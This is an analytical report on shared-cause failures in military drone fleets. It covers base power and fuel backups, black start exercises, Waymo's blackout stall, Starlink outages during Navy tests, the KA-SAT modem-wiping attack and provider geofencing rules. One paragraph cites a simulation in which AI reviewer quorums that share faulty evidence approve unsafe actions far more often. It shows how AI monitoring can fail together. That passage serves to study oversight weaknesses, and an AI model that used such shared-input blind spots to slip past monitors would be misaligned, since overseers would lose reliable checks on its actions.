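No comparable public database of joint failures seems to exist for drone fleets. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) divides threats to drones into groups such as energy, networks, hardware, software, the environment and human error. These overlap a good deal with the nuclear cause groups, so a navy could record its failures in much the same way. It would also need to count failure events to estimate the alpha factors.

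Without such counts, designers often assume independence. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a safety monitor that watches each drone's mission computer. The design meets its reliability target only if the monitor detects more than 99.91 per cent of faults. The calculation treats the monitor and the computer as independent, although the paper acknowledges that a shared power supply or clock signal could disable both. If one in a thousand of the computer's failures also stopped the monitor, the design would miss its target.

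Nuclear values are a doubtful substitute because they do not transfer well even between neighbouring reactors. The NRC's preliminary review of the 341 US events found only ten that affected similar components in more than one reactor at the same site, and six of those involved strainers. The NRC concluded that its usual figures overstate the risk across reactors, and for now it generally multiplies them by 0.1. For drone boats, the usual figures could instead understate the risk, because boats hundreds of kilometres apart may share a satellite network and software.

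Software is the hardest part to estimate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) says there is no consensus method for modelling software reliability in nuclear plants. Identical copies of a program contain the same bugs, so if a design error depends only on the input, β is close to 1 whenever all the copies receive that input. Experiments have found that even programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs.

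Shared data can have the same effect as shared code. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated groups of three AI reviewers that voted on whether to go ahead with an action. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, the group's failure rate rose from below 1 per cent to between 82 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the type of fault. In a test where two votes out of three were enough, changing only the model labels reduced unsafe decisions from 97.3 to 96.8 per cent, while giving the reviewers separate evidence sources reduced them to 6.7 per cent. These results illustrate why three drones with different software gain little protection from a bad map if all three use it. The rates do not predict how real AI models would behave, because the researchers programmed the shared fault into the simulation.

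### An adversary who chooses the cause

A navy could eventually build the missing database by keeping records. But deliberate attacks are a more basic problem, because the probabilities above describe failures that happen more or less at random.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are in general unjustified for terrorism, because attackers look for information and compare their options before acting. A hostile state can do this with far greater resources, and it can also choose when to attack. Four hours a year without contact may be tolerable at random times but much less so during a landing.

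An attacker would also change β. Most accidental faults are local, so they usually affect one terminal at a time. Someone who wants to stop a fleet has good reason to look for a cause that affects all of it, so shared causes are likely to account for a much larger portion of successful attacks than of accidents. Peacetime data on worn connectors would not show how large that portion is.

Even a careful estimate of attack probabilities may become wrong once an opponent learns of it. Suppose a navy decides that an attack on its satellite network is nine times as likely as one on its fuel depot, and spends its budget accordingly. An opponent who learns of this will prefer the depot. Brown and Cox conclude that a judgement of attack probabilities can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it. Other analysts still see a role for probabilities in studying attacks, alongside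 models in which the attacker responds to the defence. But the beta-factor model does not include an attacker, so its results are best read as estimates for accidents and ordinary faults.

### What the calculation can still rank

A designer can often choose between two arrangements without knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose the satellite network is down for a fraction u of the time, and q and β now describe only the terminals on the boat. If all the terminals use one network, the probability of losing two of them is about u + ((1 − β)q)² + βq. With two independent networks, it is about (u + (1 − β)q)² + βq. The table uses illustrative values of u = 0.001 and q = 0.01, with β = 0.05 for terminals of the same make and 0.01 for different makes.

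| Arrangement | Probability of no link | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two terminals of the same make, one network | 0.0016 | 14 |
| Three terminals of the same make, one network | 0.0015 | 13 |
| Two terminals of the same make, two networks | 0.0006 | 5 |
| Two terminals of different makes, two networks | 0.0002 | 2 |

A third terminal is a poor purchase here, and a second network is a much better one. With these terminal values, the third terminal would be the better purchase only if the network were down for less than about 48 minutes a year. A navy can probably judge whether the network is that reliable, even if it does not know the exact figure.

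The model is also useful after a failure. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, finding one terminal dead raises the probability that the other is dead too from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Bäckström and colleagues describe software used by nuclear operators that raises the estimated risk when a component fails for an unknown reason and lowers it again once staff have tested the related components successfully. A fleet's crew could likewise check the other boats' terminals before sending them out.

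For deliberate attacks, planners can ignore probabilities and assume that each shared service fails in turn. If all 24 boats use one network, losing it leaves none in contact. If half of them use a second, fully separate network, 12 remain in contact whichever network the attacker disables. To cut off all 24, the attacker would have to disable both.

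## Electric power and fuel

A planner who considers the failure of each shared service in turn can sensibly start with electricity, because most of the other services need it. Battery-powered drones run on it directly, and even diesel boats need it for their support ashore.

Civilian companies supply nearly all of this power. Dale Marks, the Pentagon official in charge of energy at bases, told Congress that 98 per cent of the department's electricity comes from off-base sources (Center for Climate & Security, 2026).

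### From the grid to the charger

High-voltage lines carry power to a substation at or near the base, where transformers reduce the voltage, and cables then carry the power to the buildings. A drone unit uses this power for battery chargers, ground control stations and the network equipment that links those stations to the drones and to headquarters. The unit also needs air conditioning, because its computers produce a lot of heat. When the cooling stops, the equipment soon overheats and shuts down, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*.

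Faults closer to the start of this chain cause wider disruption. A damaged cable may cut power to one building, while a failed substation can cut power to the whole base. For *The Hidden Security Challenge*, Santos (2026) interviewed 26 specialists in defence, energy and government, with Michigan as the main case. Most trusted the long-distance transmission system and worried more about local lines, which storms damage more often. Santos still places the major risks to bases in the large-scale system, where failures are rarer but can disrupt many bases at once.

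### The backup chain

When the grid fails, batteries power the most important equipment for the seconds or minutes until diesel generators start. The generators draw fuel from a tank beside them, which trucks refill from a depot. The depot gets its fuel by pipeline, ship or rail. The base also needs water for drinking, sanitation, firefighting and some cooling systems.

The first few hours of this chain are fairly independent of the grid. After that, the two begin to share causes.

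| Backup | What it needs | How a long grid outage can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Regular charging, replacement when old | They run down if the generator does not start |
| Diesel generators | Fuel, servicing, spare parts | Mechanics and parts come from the same blacked-out region |
| Gas generators | Pressure in the pipeline | Electric compressors stop |
| Fuel deliveries | Depot pumps, trucks, drivers | Pumps without their own generator stop |
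| Water | Electric pumps and treatment works | Supply fails when the water company's own backup runs out |

Stockton and Paczkowski (2019), in *Strengthening Mission Assurance Against Emerging Threats*, point out that power stations increasingly burn natural gas while gas pipelines increasingly rely on electric compressors. A power outage can therefore cut off the gas that power stations need to restore electricity. A growing number of planned backup systems on bases would use gas from the same pipelines.

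For this reason, a generator's record in short tests does not reliably predict whether it will still be running on the tenth day of a blackout. An analyst who multiplies the probability of a grid failure by the probability that a generator fails to start leaves out the chance that the generator starts but later lacks something it needs to keep running.

### How long a drone unit could keep flying

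A rough calculation helps to find the weakest part of a backup system. Take the twenty quadcopters from the earlier example of a shielded container, with these illustrative assumptions:

- Each drone makes six half-hour flights a day, or 120 sorties for the unit.
- Recharging after a sortie takes 0.25 kWh from the supply, including losses.
- The control station and network equipment draw 3 kW around the clock, and their cooling draws 2 kW.
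- The generator produces 3 kWh from a litre of diesel and has a 500-litre tank.
- A backup battery holds 10 kWh, and each drone has three charged batteries when the outage begins.

The unit uses 24 × 5 = 120 kWh a day for its equipment and 120 × 0.25 = 30 kWh for charging. The tank holds enough diesel for 500 × 3 = 1,500 kWh, so the fuel lasts 1,500 ÷ 150 = 10 days.

| Situation | Fuel lasts | Sorties possible |
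|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10 days | 1,200 |
| Half as many sorties a day | 11 days | About 670 |
| Tank only half full at the start | 5 days | 600 |
| Cooling not connected to the generator | Almost 15 days on paper | Few, because the control station overheats |
| Generator does not start | Not applicable | About 10 in two hours, then the control station loses power |

Charging drone batteries uses only a fifth of the electricity, so flying less saves little fuel. In the worst case, shown in the last row, a unit flying at its usual pace would still have about 50 charged drone batteries when its control station lost power. A second generator or a larger station battery would help this unit more than extra drone batteries.

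Ten days may also be optimistic. Stockton and Paczkowski expect emergency generators to start breaking down in blackouts that last more than a week, just as fuel deliveries become harder to keep up. The Department of Defense's *Metrics and Standards for Assessment of Energy Resilience* (2021) tells bases to plan for at least 14 days of disruption. This unit would need 700 litres of diesel, and probably a spare generator, to last that long.

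### What black start exercises found

The most direct test of a base's backup power is a "black start" exercise, in which the base disconnects from the grid for several hours and tries to keep working. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began running these exercises in 2018 and had run them at 33 bases by September 2025, for up to 15 hours at a time. US law requires each military branch to hold at least five a year until 2032.

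MIT News describes mostly mundane faults. Some backup batteries were too old to last until the generators took over, and whole communications rooms lost their phones and computers. Some generators failed because nobody had serviced them regularly or refuelled them during the exercise. Staff had assumed that a generator supplied their entire building when it supplied only part of it, and electricians had often left air conditioning off the emergency circuits. In one hangar, water pressure dropped just as a switch was reset, which set off the fire-suppression system and filled the hangar with foam.

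In November 2020, generators at Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey started immediately at some facilities but not at others (Stapleton, 2020, *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*). A base that neglects one generator has probably neglected others, so poor maintenance is a shared cause of failure.

These accounts identify weak points but give no failure rates, so they do not establish how common those weak points are. They may also make the bases look somewhat better prepared than they are. *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (Steber, 2026) describes an eight-hour exercise in Georgia in April 2026. The Army had chosen the base two years earlier, and its staff knew the month but not the day. For a year beforehand, they tested a circuit at each of the two sites every month, and found and corrected generator faults. That preparation may have been more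 useful than the exercise itself, but an unplanned blackout would not give staff time to rehearse.

An eight-hour exercise is also too short to test fuel deliveries, because the drone unit above would use about a thirtieth of its tank in that time.

Bases that have not held an exercise may be worse off. Santos reports that bases seldom check their backup supplies and that some missions have no working generator, but bases this on interviews and gives no count. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that maintenance is underfunded across US military facilities. *Better Information on Risks and Challenges Needed to Improve Oversight* (2026), published in August, puts the backlog at $285 billion. The services fund about 80 per cent of their maintenance needs, against a goal of 90 per cent, and the department has not fully determined the risk to its missions. These figures cover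 all kinds of facilities, from runways to barracks, and the GAO does not say how much of the backlog concerns electrical equipment.

### When a whole region loses power

Real outages have lasted much longer than the exercises. *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 military installations in Texas lost power for several days during a winter storm in February 2021. A week after a typhoon hit Guam in May 2023, the island's power company had restored only about a quarter of the supply. Andersen Air Force Base kept its resupply and evacuation flights going with its own generators and fuel reserves.

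The case closest to a drone fleet resulted from a political decision. In July 2016, after a failed coup, the Turkish government cut off mains power to Incirlik Air Base for nearly a week. The United States was using the base to fly crewed and uncrewed aircraft against Islamic State. The aircraft still worked, but a study cited by Stockton and Paczkowski found that the base, running on standby generators, had to fly fewer sorties and that a longer cut would have ended flying altogether.

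How soon a base regains power depends on whom the electricity company reconnects first. Dockery and colleagues found no federal law, regulation or state utility code that puts military bases ahead of ordinary customers. California is a partial exception because its utilities spare essential defence agencies from planned rolling blackouts, but that does not help after storm damage.

The Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon had not told the electricity industry which functions it needed restored first, or what level of service those functions required. A company willing to help, but with only one repair crew, might therefore reconnect a base's housing before the fuel terminal that supplies the base's generators.

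An attacker could also prolong an outage. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept their access for at least five years in some cases. The agencies judged that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying and that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

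The agencies described the group's access but no blackout it had caused, so the warning is evidence of preparation and does not establish how much damage an attack would do. The range of targets matters most for a base because its backup power depends on energy, transport and water. An opponent with access to several of these sectors could interrupt mains power and fuel deliveries in the same week.

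### The San Francisco blackout

A fleet can fail in a blackout even when its machines are well charged. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars had their own batteries, but the traffic lights lost power.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) said in a later filing to California's utilities regulator that these requests caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about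 an hour later.

Such a backlog can form when requests only modestly exceed what the team can handle. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, each for seven or eight minutes. Every car has the same software and works as designed, but they all need help from the same few people at once.

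According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably confusing stops with cars. It also reported 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage, and a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, which Waymo's filing does not mention. Waymo has an interest in how the regulator sees the event, but the mechanism it describes is plausible and not especially flattering to the company.

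The blackout also affected the fleet by cutting power to Waymo's own facilities. At about 3 pm, the company had already begun calling cars back to the depot.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A navy that has one operator supervise many boats faces the same problem. If it staffs for an average day, an event that makes every boat request instructions at once will overwhelm its operators, and adding boats will lengthen the queue.

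### Microgrids, reactors and fuel stocks

A microgrid is a small local network with its own power sources that can disconnect from the public grid and keep running. Marine Corps Air Station Miramar in California has one. During a heatwave in August 2020, the base used it at the local utility's request, freeing enough electricity for about 2,000 homes.

Microgrids with on-site generation are expensive. The Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program (ERCIP) Project List by State/Country* for the 2026 budget includes $20.6 million for one at an Army reserve centre in California and about $124 million for one at a Space Force station on Cape Cod. The request for the whole programme was $722.9 million, according to the department's *Special Program Considerations*. Dockery and colleagues estimate that installing sophisticated on-site generation at every base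 would take decades and cost tens of billions of dollars. Dockery works for a company that sells energy equipment to the Navy, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

A microgrid's value in a long outage depends on its fuel. *Fortifying energy resiliency and preparedness*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, describes an Army site that combines 31 MW of solar panels with diesel generators and a 40 MWh battery, and that has kept working through unexpected grid failures. The battery lasts two hours at its full output of 20 MW. After that, the site relies on solar power and diesel. A microgrid that burns pipeline gas could fail along with the grid it is meant to replace.

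Small nuclear reactors would remove the need for frequent fuel deliveries. An executive order requires the Army to have one running on a US base by the end of September 2028, and the Army has named nine candidate sites. Borders (2026) told Congress in *Energy, Installations, and Environment Update* that the Air Force is preparing another at Eielson in Alaska. These reactors are still planned, so drone units cannot use them yet. A base with a single reactor would also need another power source whenever the reactor shut down.

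Many of the Defense Science Board's recommendations are cheaper. It wants bases to agree on restoration priorities with their utilities, include resilience requirements in supply contracts and extend black start exercises to civilian infrastructure off base. It also says bases should consider refitting existing solar panels, many of which shut down when the grid fails, so that they can power critical buildings on their own. The board suggests that private power producers connect idle backup generators and run them in normal times. Regular use would reveal problems such as a dead starter battery before an emergency.

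The board recommends that a single Pentagon office oversee bulk fuel supplies and report each year on the civilian infrastructure they depend on. It also wants commanders to be able to track fuel shipments almost in real time. These measures could reveal which depots have no backup power, although they would not keep the pumps running. A generator for a pump costs far less than a microgrid. The board also warns that a water solution that lasts only a day or two is not enough.

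The exercises are also fairly cheap. Early ones cost $250,000 to $500,000 each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It makes sense for a base to hold one before it buys anything larger, since a new microgrid does not help a control room whose air conditioning is on the wrong circuit. For a small drone unit, the next purchases would probably be a larger tank and a second generator. Spending only on equipment inside the fence has limited benefit, however, because the staff live outside it and need water, hospitals and fuel for their own cars.

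### The 99.9 per cent target

Section 2920 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires that, by the end of fiscal year 2030, energy for every critical mission at every base be available at least 99.9 per cent of each fiscal year, which allows about 8.8 hours without power. For the most critical missions, the Pentagon can require up to 99.9999 per cent, which allows about 32 seconds a year. The law also directs planners to favour permanent power sources over emergency generators. This makes sense because staff quickly notice when equipment they use every day breaks down.

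The number of missions that already meet the standard does not seem to be public. Marks (2026), in *Energy, Installations and Environment Update*, wrote of "significant progress in fielding microgrids". Some of the people Santos interviewed were less encouraging. They said working-level staff had received clear signals that targets were "not achieved", but a culture of secrecy about weaknesses kept these signals from reaching senior leaders.

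An annual availability percentage is also an awkward measure of rare disasters. A base with an untested generator can meet the target every year if its local grid is reliable. If the base then loses all power for two weeks, its availability for that year falls to about 96 per cent, but its earlier figures would not have shown the risk. Because the target applies to each base separately, twelve bases that lose power in the same week count the same as twelve that lose it in different months.

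## Outages and attacks on satellite communications

A base that keeps its generators running through a blackout can still lose contact with its boats. Once the boats are beyond ordinary radio range, every command passes through a satellite company's equipment and software, and the base can repair hardly any of it.

### The path of a command

When an operator on shore sends a boat a new destination over Starlink, the message travels by internet cable to a point of presence, where Starlink's network joins the rest of the internet. Core network software on ground computers works out which satellite is serving the boat at that moment and routes the message to a gateway, a site with dishes that transmit to satellites. The satellite that receives the message may pass it by laser to others until it reaches one above the boat. The boat's terminal, a flat antenna with a modem, then delivers it to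 the autopilot. Video and position reports return by the same route.

An account system also records which terminals are entitled to service. According to Starlink's *Progress 2025*, the company gives free service to customers in disaster areas, including those with suspended accounts. This implies that a suspended account normally gets no service, even if the terminal and satellites are working. If a navy registers a whole fleet under one account, an administrative mistake could cut off every boat. A provider can also withhold service on purpose, as Ukrainian troops have found.

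| Part that fails | Who loses service | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | One boat | A repair or a second terminal |
| One satellite | Hardly anyone | The terminal switches to another satellite |
| One gateway | Usually nobody for long | Satellites send the traffic to another gateway |
| Core network | Possibly every user in the world | The company's engineers |
| Account record | Every terminal on that account | The company's staff |

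### Why thousands of satellites share one core network

Starlink has many redundant satellites and gateways. The company reports more than 9,000 active satellites, with several always in view of each terminal, and more than 100 gateway sites in the United States alone. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the satellites used their lasers to reach gateways elsewhere in Europe, and Starlink says the service kept working throughout.

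However, moving satellites need constant coordination. Each one circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes, so it soon passes out of a boat's view, and terminals switch between satellites many times a minute. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains that central software, called the control plane, manages these switches, chooses routes and spreads the load. Traffic also has to pass through Starlink's own ground network before reaching any other provider. A boat therefore can't communicate through a working satellite overhead if the control plane has failed.

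Extra satellites have the same limit as extra terminals on one network. Suppose each satellite is unusable 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a terminal has four in view, and the core network is down 0.05 per cent of the time. Satellite faults then leave the boat without service for about five seconds a year, and core network outages add more than four hours.

The size of the constellation protects it against an enemy who destroys satellites one at a time, which is one reason the armed forces value it. The ground infrastructure is more concentrated. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, warns investors that an outage at a data centre or ground station could affect command and control, and that a disruption in one component can have cascading effects. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning confirms that the dependency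 exists but does not show how often it causes trouble.

### The Navy's tests off California

A worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 set two dozen Navy boats adrift and halted their test for almost an hour, according to Jeans (2026) in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, drew on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

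In April 2025, Starlink had struggled to carry the data needed to control all the boats and flying drones in a series of Navy tests in California. The Navy's safety report states that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also describes faults with the Silvus radios and the Viasat network system. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent loss of the Starlink connection disrupted another series of tests, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

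The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the tests, and neither the Navy nor SpaceX commented. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that the department "leverages multiple, robust, resilient systems for its broad network". The department as a whole may well have such systems, but a boat whose operators can reach it through only one system is cut off when that system fails. In August the operators evidently had no backup that could keep the test going.

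Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Jeans that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage during an operation, because the service is cheap and available almost everywhere. This is a reasonable argument for using Starlink but a weaker one for relying on it alone, since a fleet can carry a second link and still keep most of those benefits.

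The tests were disrupted for two different reasons. In August the boats lost the whole service, which would have happened with four boats as well as with twenty-four. In April the service was running, but the number of vehicles and the data they needed put too much strain on it. Buying more capacity from the same company could ease the April problem but would not prevent an outage like the one in August.

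### Three worldwide outages in eight weeks

SpaceX has explained one of its outages in the summer of 2025, but apparently not the one that stopped the boats. The outage it explained was on 24 July, when users around the world lost service for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice president of engineering, attributed it to a "failure of key internal software services", according to ISPreview's *Starlink Says Global Broadband Outage Caused by Internal Software Failure* (2025). SpaceX later told resellers that the cause was an upgrade procedure on the ground computers that host the control plane, according to an industry report cited by ThousandEyes.

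Outside measurements support this account. All regions failed at once and stayed down for longer than a satellite takes to circle the Earth. ThousandEyes reasoned that if satellites had failed, service would have come and gone from region to region as faulty and working satellites passed overhead. Many terminals kept searching for a satellite without connecting, while others reached a ground station but could get no further. When service returned, terminals reconnected gradually, with no regional pattern. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025), based on traffic through Cloudflare's own network, gives much the same starting time and duration, and reports that traffic from Yemen and Sudan fell by about half.

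The Navy's trouble in August could have been part of a worldwide outage on the 18th, but Jeans does not give the day. Combs (2025), in *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems*, reported that users began to notice the outage at about 5.35 pm GMT, mid-morning in California, and that the cause was not yet clear. SpaceX does not seem to have published an explanation since. A faulty upgrade could have caused this outage too, but the explanation for the July outage is not evidence that it did.

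Another outage followed on 15 September. ISPreview reported that it lasted about an hour in the United Kingdom, again without a known cause. Notebookcheck (2025) quoted the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that Starlink was down along the whole front line. The article also suggested a solar storm as the cause, but only because forecasters had warned of one for the same hours.

| Date in 2025 | Duration | Cause given by SpaceX | Reported military effect |
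|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | About 2.5 hours | Failure of core-network software | Starshield possibly offline |
| 18 August | Almost an hour for the boats, if this was the outage that stopped them | Apparently none | Probably the Navy's test |
| 15 September | About an hour in the United Kingdom | Apparently none | Loss of service on Ukraine's front line |

Together these outages lasted about four and a half hours, or 0.05 per cent of a year. That is more than twice the roughly two hours a year that the American aviation standard for drone control links allows from all causes, and the July outage alone would have exceeded that limit. One summer is weak evidence of a long-term rate, but the July outage lasted about three times the 48 minutes a year at which, in the earlier comparison, a second network became a better purchase than a third terminal.

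A military version of the service may not avoid the problem. Starshield, SpaceX's secured satellite service for governments and armed forces, relies on the Starlink network. The day after the July outage, Daily Maverick (2025) carried a report that it was unclear whether Starshield had been affected. ABI Research's *When the Sky Went Dark* later stated that the US Space Force had confirmed that Starshield went offline. This needs better confirmation, because ABI is a market-research firm reporting it second-hand. If it is correct, a fleet with both Starlink and Starshield terminals on every boat would have lost both links at the same time.

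### How congestion grows with the fleet

Congestion begins when vehicles try to send more data than their shared link can carry. Video is usually the largest part of that data, and it travels from the boat to the shore, the slower direction on Starlink. The company gives typical speeds of just over 30 megabits per second (Mbps) for uploads and more than 200 Mbps for downloads. According to Altagrove's *Starlink*, the company's planned satellites should multiply download capacity by 10 and upload capacity by 24, which suggests that it considers uploads the tighter limit.

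A boat has to compress its video heavily to send it live. The eight Corsairs described earlier brought back 17 terabytes for about 500 hours of footage, an average of roughly 76 Mbps, which is more than twice the upload speed of a typical terminal.

Suppose each vehicle sends 4 Mbps of compressed video by radio to a support craft, which forwards everything through one Starlink terminal with 30 Mbps of upload capacity. The arrangement and the 4 Mbps figure are illustrative.

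| Vehicles | Video to send | Capacity per vehicle | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 Mbps | 7.5 Mbps | Clear video, almost half the link free |
| 7 | 28 Mbps | 4.3 Mbps | Clear video, hardly any margin |
| 8 | 32 Mbps | 3.8 Mbps | Slight overload |
| 12 | 48 Mbps | 2.5 Mbps | Video late, frozen or broken up |
| 24 | 96 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps | Less than a third of the video gets through |

A test with four or even seven vehicles would not reveal the problem. With twelve, the terminal receives 18 more megabits per second than it can send. If the equipment stores the excess, the queue reaches 180 megabits after ten seconds, and new pictures take six seconds to get through. A GARC at cruising speed travels nearly 70 metres in that time, so an operator steering it by video would be reacting to a scene the boat had already left. In practice, equipment usually discards data before the queue gets very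 long, and the operator sees a frozen or broken picture instead.

The same reasoning applies if every boat has its own terminal, because boats close together share the satellite capacity for their area, though the total would be different. Jeans does not report where the bottleneck was in the April tests. It could have been partly in the Silvus radios or the Viasat system.

Congestion is easier to remedy than an outage. Position reports and new destinations take very little data. At 50 kilobits per second for each vehicle, all 24 would need only 1.2 Mbps, so equipment that prioritizes these messages over video could keep the whole fleet under control while the pictures deteriorated. Cutting the video to 1 Mbps per vehicle, or sending it only from boats that had found something, would also bring the fleet back within the limit.

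An outage can also congest the backup network. If 24 boats lose Starlink and switch to a backup with 10 Mbps of shared upload capacity, each gets about 0.4 Mbps. Even if the backup works perfectly for a single boat, a navy can't know whether to rely on it without testing it with every boat switching over at once.

### The attack on KA-SAT

In the Starlink outages, terminals could reconnect once the core network recovered. The attack on KA-SAT, a communications satellite serving Europe, did longer-lasting harm because it disabled equipment on customers' premises. It began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

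Viasat, the American company that owns the satellite, described the attack in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Shortly after 3 am GMT, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay connected. The attackers had also broken into the part of the ground network that staff used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote important data in the memory of many modems at once. Starting at about 4.15 am, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

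The attack on Viasat's network disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including most of the active ones in Ukraine. Viasat found no sign of damage to the satellite. The modems had no electrical damage, but they could not use the network. The attack had cut the path for commands at the customer's end, through a management system that all the modems shared.

On 10 May 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and other allies blamed Russia for hacking the American satellite company Viasat an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. The main target was believed to be the Ukrainian military, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported that Ukrainian forces, which used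 Viasat for command and control, suffered an immediate and significant loss of communications.

Viasat, however, says that the government customers it managed directly kept their service. Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian forces had bought the ordinary broadband service through a distributor. The attack affected only one consumer section of the network, which a subsidiary of the European satellite operator Eutelsat ran for Viasat. Customers in other sections used the same satellite without interruption, so managing parts of one provider's network separately can limit a common-mode failure.

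A military buyer could ask for that kind of separation in a contract. The Defense Science Board's *Commercial Space System Access and Integrity* (2024) recommends requiring resilience in contracts for commercial space services and paying more for services that provide it. The buyer would need to specify which parts must be separate, because a dedicated satellite beam gives little protection if the same staff and software manage every terminal.

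### The wind turbines that lost their link

The attack also affected machines unconnected to the war. Enercon, a German manufacturer, lost remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. Turbines in places without mobile coverage were monitored over a satellite link, which their owners got through an intermediary, Euroskypark, according to pv magazine's *Satellite cyber attack paralyzes 11GW of German wind turbines* (2022). An owner could easily have known the intermediary's name but not which satellite it used.

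Enercon said in its first statement, published by EVWind, that the turbines were still running in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. Its service teams had lost the connection they used to monitor the turbines and correct faults remotely. Grid operators could still limit the turbines' output when necessary. A spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Power Technology, expected no effect on grid stability because those operators had redundant communications.

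The turbines therefore had a single point of failure for maintenance but more than one link for grid control. This was probably a sensible use of money, since a turbine can run for some time without remote maintenance. But the longer the link stayed down, the more likely a fault was to go unnoticed, and Enercon had to ask owners to report problems themselves.

Recovery was slow because technicians had to go from site to site. About four weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms, which contained just over half of the affected turbines. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, it had reconnected 1,217 wind farms and more than 95 per cent of the turbines, according to EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Most sites needed a new modem, while some switched to a mobile connection. Enercon had secured a large stock of modems early, so it worked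 at this pace even with fairly good access to spare parts. The company also found that many wind farms had no backup link and began preparing mobile equipment to provide one.

Viasat reported in March that a factory reset could fully restore the modems, but in May the British government quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands of terminals could not be repaired. The difference mattered little to a wind farm whose modem could no longer receive a repair over the satellite link. Viasat restored some modems remotely, but it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

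Drone boats would be harder to repair than wind turbines, which stay in one place. A similar attack on a fleet's terminals could leave 24 boats at sea, unable to receive a recall order even though their engines and the satellites still worked. Each boat would have to return to port without instructions, or wait for someone to collect it, before a crew could replace its terminal.

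## Restrictions imposed by the satellite provider

The attackers who hit KA-SAT disabled its modems but left the satellite working. A provider can cut off chosen customers without damaging anything, by changing the rules that decide which terminals its network serves. SpaceX used such rules against Russian drones early in 2026. In the autumn, similar limits cut off Ukrainian drones, and the people involved still disagree about who was responsible.

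### How a network can refuse a working terminal

The ground software that checks accounts and assigns satellites also needs each terminal's approximate location. Two positions taken a few seconds apart give the terminal's speed. The software can check the account, location and speed against a set of rules before it allows any data through.

| Rule | What the software checks | Example from the war in Ukraine |
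|---|---|---|
| Account list | Whether the terminal is on a list of permitted users | Only registered terminals get service |
| Geographic limit | Where the terminal is | Ukrainian forces get no service over Russian territory |
| Speed limit | How fast the terminal is moving | Ordinary terminals lose contact at a little over 70 km/h |

A provider can also combine these rules. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) explains that special accounts identify Ukraine's military users and exempt them from the ordinary speed limit. Two identical drones with identical terminals may get different service because of a single account record in the provider's computers.

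A rule like this affects every machine it selects, so within that group the beta factor is close to 1, and a spare terminal on the same kind of account does not help. The rule is also hard for a crew to detect, because a terminal under a speed limit works perfectly while the drone is stationary on the ground and so passes an ordinary pre-flight check. Recovery can be quick, however, because a provider can lift the rule overnight and nobody has to replace any modems.

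### The block on Russian terminals

By early 2026, Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones so pilots could steer them by video to targets far behind the front. Ukraine could not ask for a general shutdown because its own army depended on the same network.

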